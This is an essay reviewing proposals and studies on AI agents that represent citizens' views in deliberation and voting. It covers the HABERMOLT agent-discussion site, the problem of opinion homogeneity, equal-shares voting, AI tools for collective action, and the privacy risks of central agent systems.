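A mediator still needs people to turn up and write. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that reads every bill and votes on it for them according to their views. Few people have time to read even one bill, while companies can pay lobbyists to read them all. With such an agent, a night nurse could influence a law on hospital shifts that she would otherwise never have heard of.

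The agent would have to know what she thinks. Gudiño-Rosero tested how well language models can do this, using choices Brazilians had made between pairs of policies from the programs of the two main presidential candidates in 2022. Models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest better than a rule that left-wing people always prefer the left-wing candidate's policies. That rule is easy to beat, since most people disagree with their own side about something. The models also improved estimates of what the whole group wanted. They date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but Pew's twins, which ran on a 2026 model, were still often wrong about the public's views.

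The best evidence on agents that people actually use comes from *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), a public website where 159 agents have discussed 140 questions. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and then joins discussions on its own, where it writes an opinion for the user and ranks proposed group statements. The website then declares a winning statement. The user can change anything the agent has written.

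The agents' opinions were too alike. The researchers scored the similarity of opinions within each discussion on a scale where 1 means two texts are about as similar as possible. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes scored 0.745 on average. The score was 0.649 when agents had first interviewed their users about the question, though only 33 opinions were written this way. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same words. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. The opinions seem to have come partly from the language model itself.

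Users could correct their agents' opinions, but of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the website, only 8 had ever revised one. Low and colleagues emailed users each week about the action most likely to misrepresent them, and they think corrections need to be even easier. A correction also doesn't change the opinions the agent gave in earlier discussions, so the people who use their agents most have the most to fix. The website is small and its decisions aren't binding, so people might pay more attention if their agents were voting on their taxes.

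Some voting rules can limit the damage from biased AI agents. Pournaras (2025), in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, reports that proportional methods are less sensitive to AI's biases when AI votes for people who would otherwise abstain. The Swiss city of Aarau used a proportional method called equal shares when 1,703 residents decided how to spend 50,000 francs. Each voter controls an equal part of the budget, and a project wins if its supporters can cover its cost from their parts. If 300 biased agents had joined the vote, they would have controlled about 15 percent of the money. Under the usual rule, which funds the most popular projects first, 300 identical votes could have decided most of the close contests. Equal shares can't help when an election has only one winner, as in a presidential race.

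### Tools for acting together

Peixoto (2025), in *The Algorithmic Hand*, argues that better discussion is not enough, because governments often ignore what most people want even when it is well known. For example, the US Congress has not required background checks for all gun buyers, despite broad support in both parties. Peixoto would use AI to help people put pressure on institutions. One imagined tool would estimate, for a movement, that 5,000 more calls by Wednesday would raise an amendment's chance of passing from 32 to 47 percent. Another would find groups that could work together for a month, such as food charities and environmentalists who dislike the same farm subsidy.

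None of these tools exists at scale, but the British government already has something similar. Peixoto notes that it has adopted Parlex, which predicts how members of parliament will react to a proposed policy. If ministers can use Parlex to forecast a rebellion, there is a good case for giving campaigners a tool that does the same.

Peixoto also imagines a public record of who has made calls, knocked on doors or given money. This could help with the problem in Fearon's model, where 70 cheated citizens stay at home because none of them knows what the others will do. A variation would work even better because nobody would have to go first. People could pledge in secret to protest, and the system would reveal the pledges only once 30 had signed, which is enough to unseat the ruler.

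But whoever ran that system would see the list when it had only 20 names. A ruler with access could arrest those 20 people, or offer them jobs, before the other signers knew about them. Peixoto gives the example of American civil rights workers in the early 1960s, who rented special telephone lines to get around hostile white operators and used them to report violence and coordinate their response. The FBI was listening, but the lines were still useful because the movement decided who could use them and what to do with the reports.

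Lavi's agents would create a more dangerous file, containing the political views of every citizen. Lavi replies that armies and banks protect their secrets online, and that people would have less need for political privacy in a society where power was widely shared. The second point holds only if power stays shared. Lavi admits that leaders would have to build the system and then give up power to it, and compares the project to Pascal's wager, because it may never work but not trying guarantees failure. The wager leaves out a third outcome, in which someone builds the system and a ruler takes it over. The ruler would then know what everyone wanted and control the agents that voted for them.

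Citizens could run their agents on their own computers, where no central office could read the agents' notes. Open models small enough for a laptop make this possible, and HABERMOLT already accepts agents that users run themselves. But this doesn't make the agents more faithful. The opinions of agents that ran outside the website scored 0.747 for similarity, almost the same as those of agents that ran on it. Interviewing people about each question produced more varied opinions, but it takes time that the agents were meant to save.
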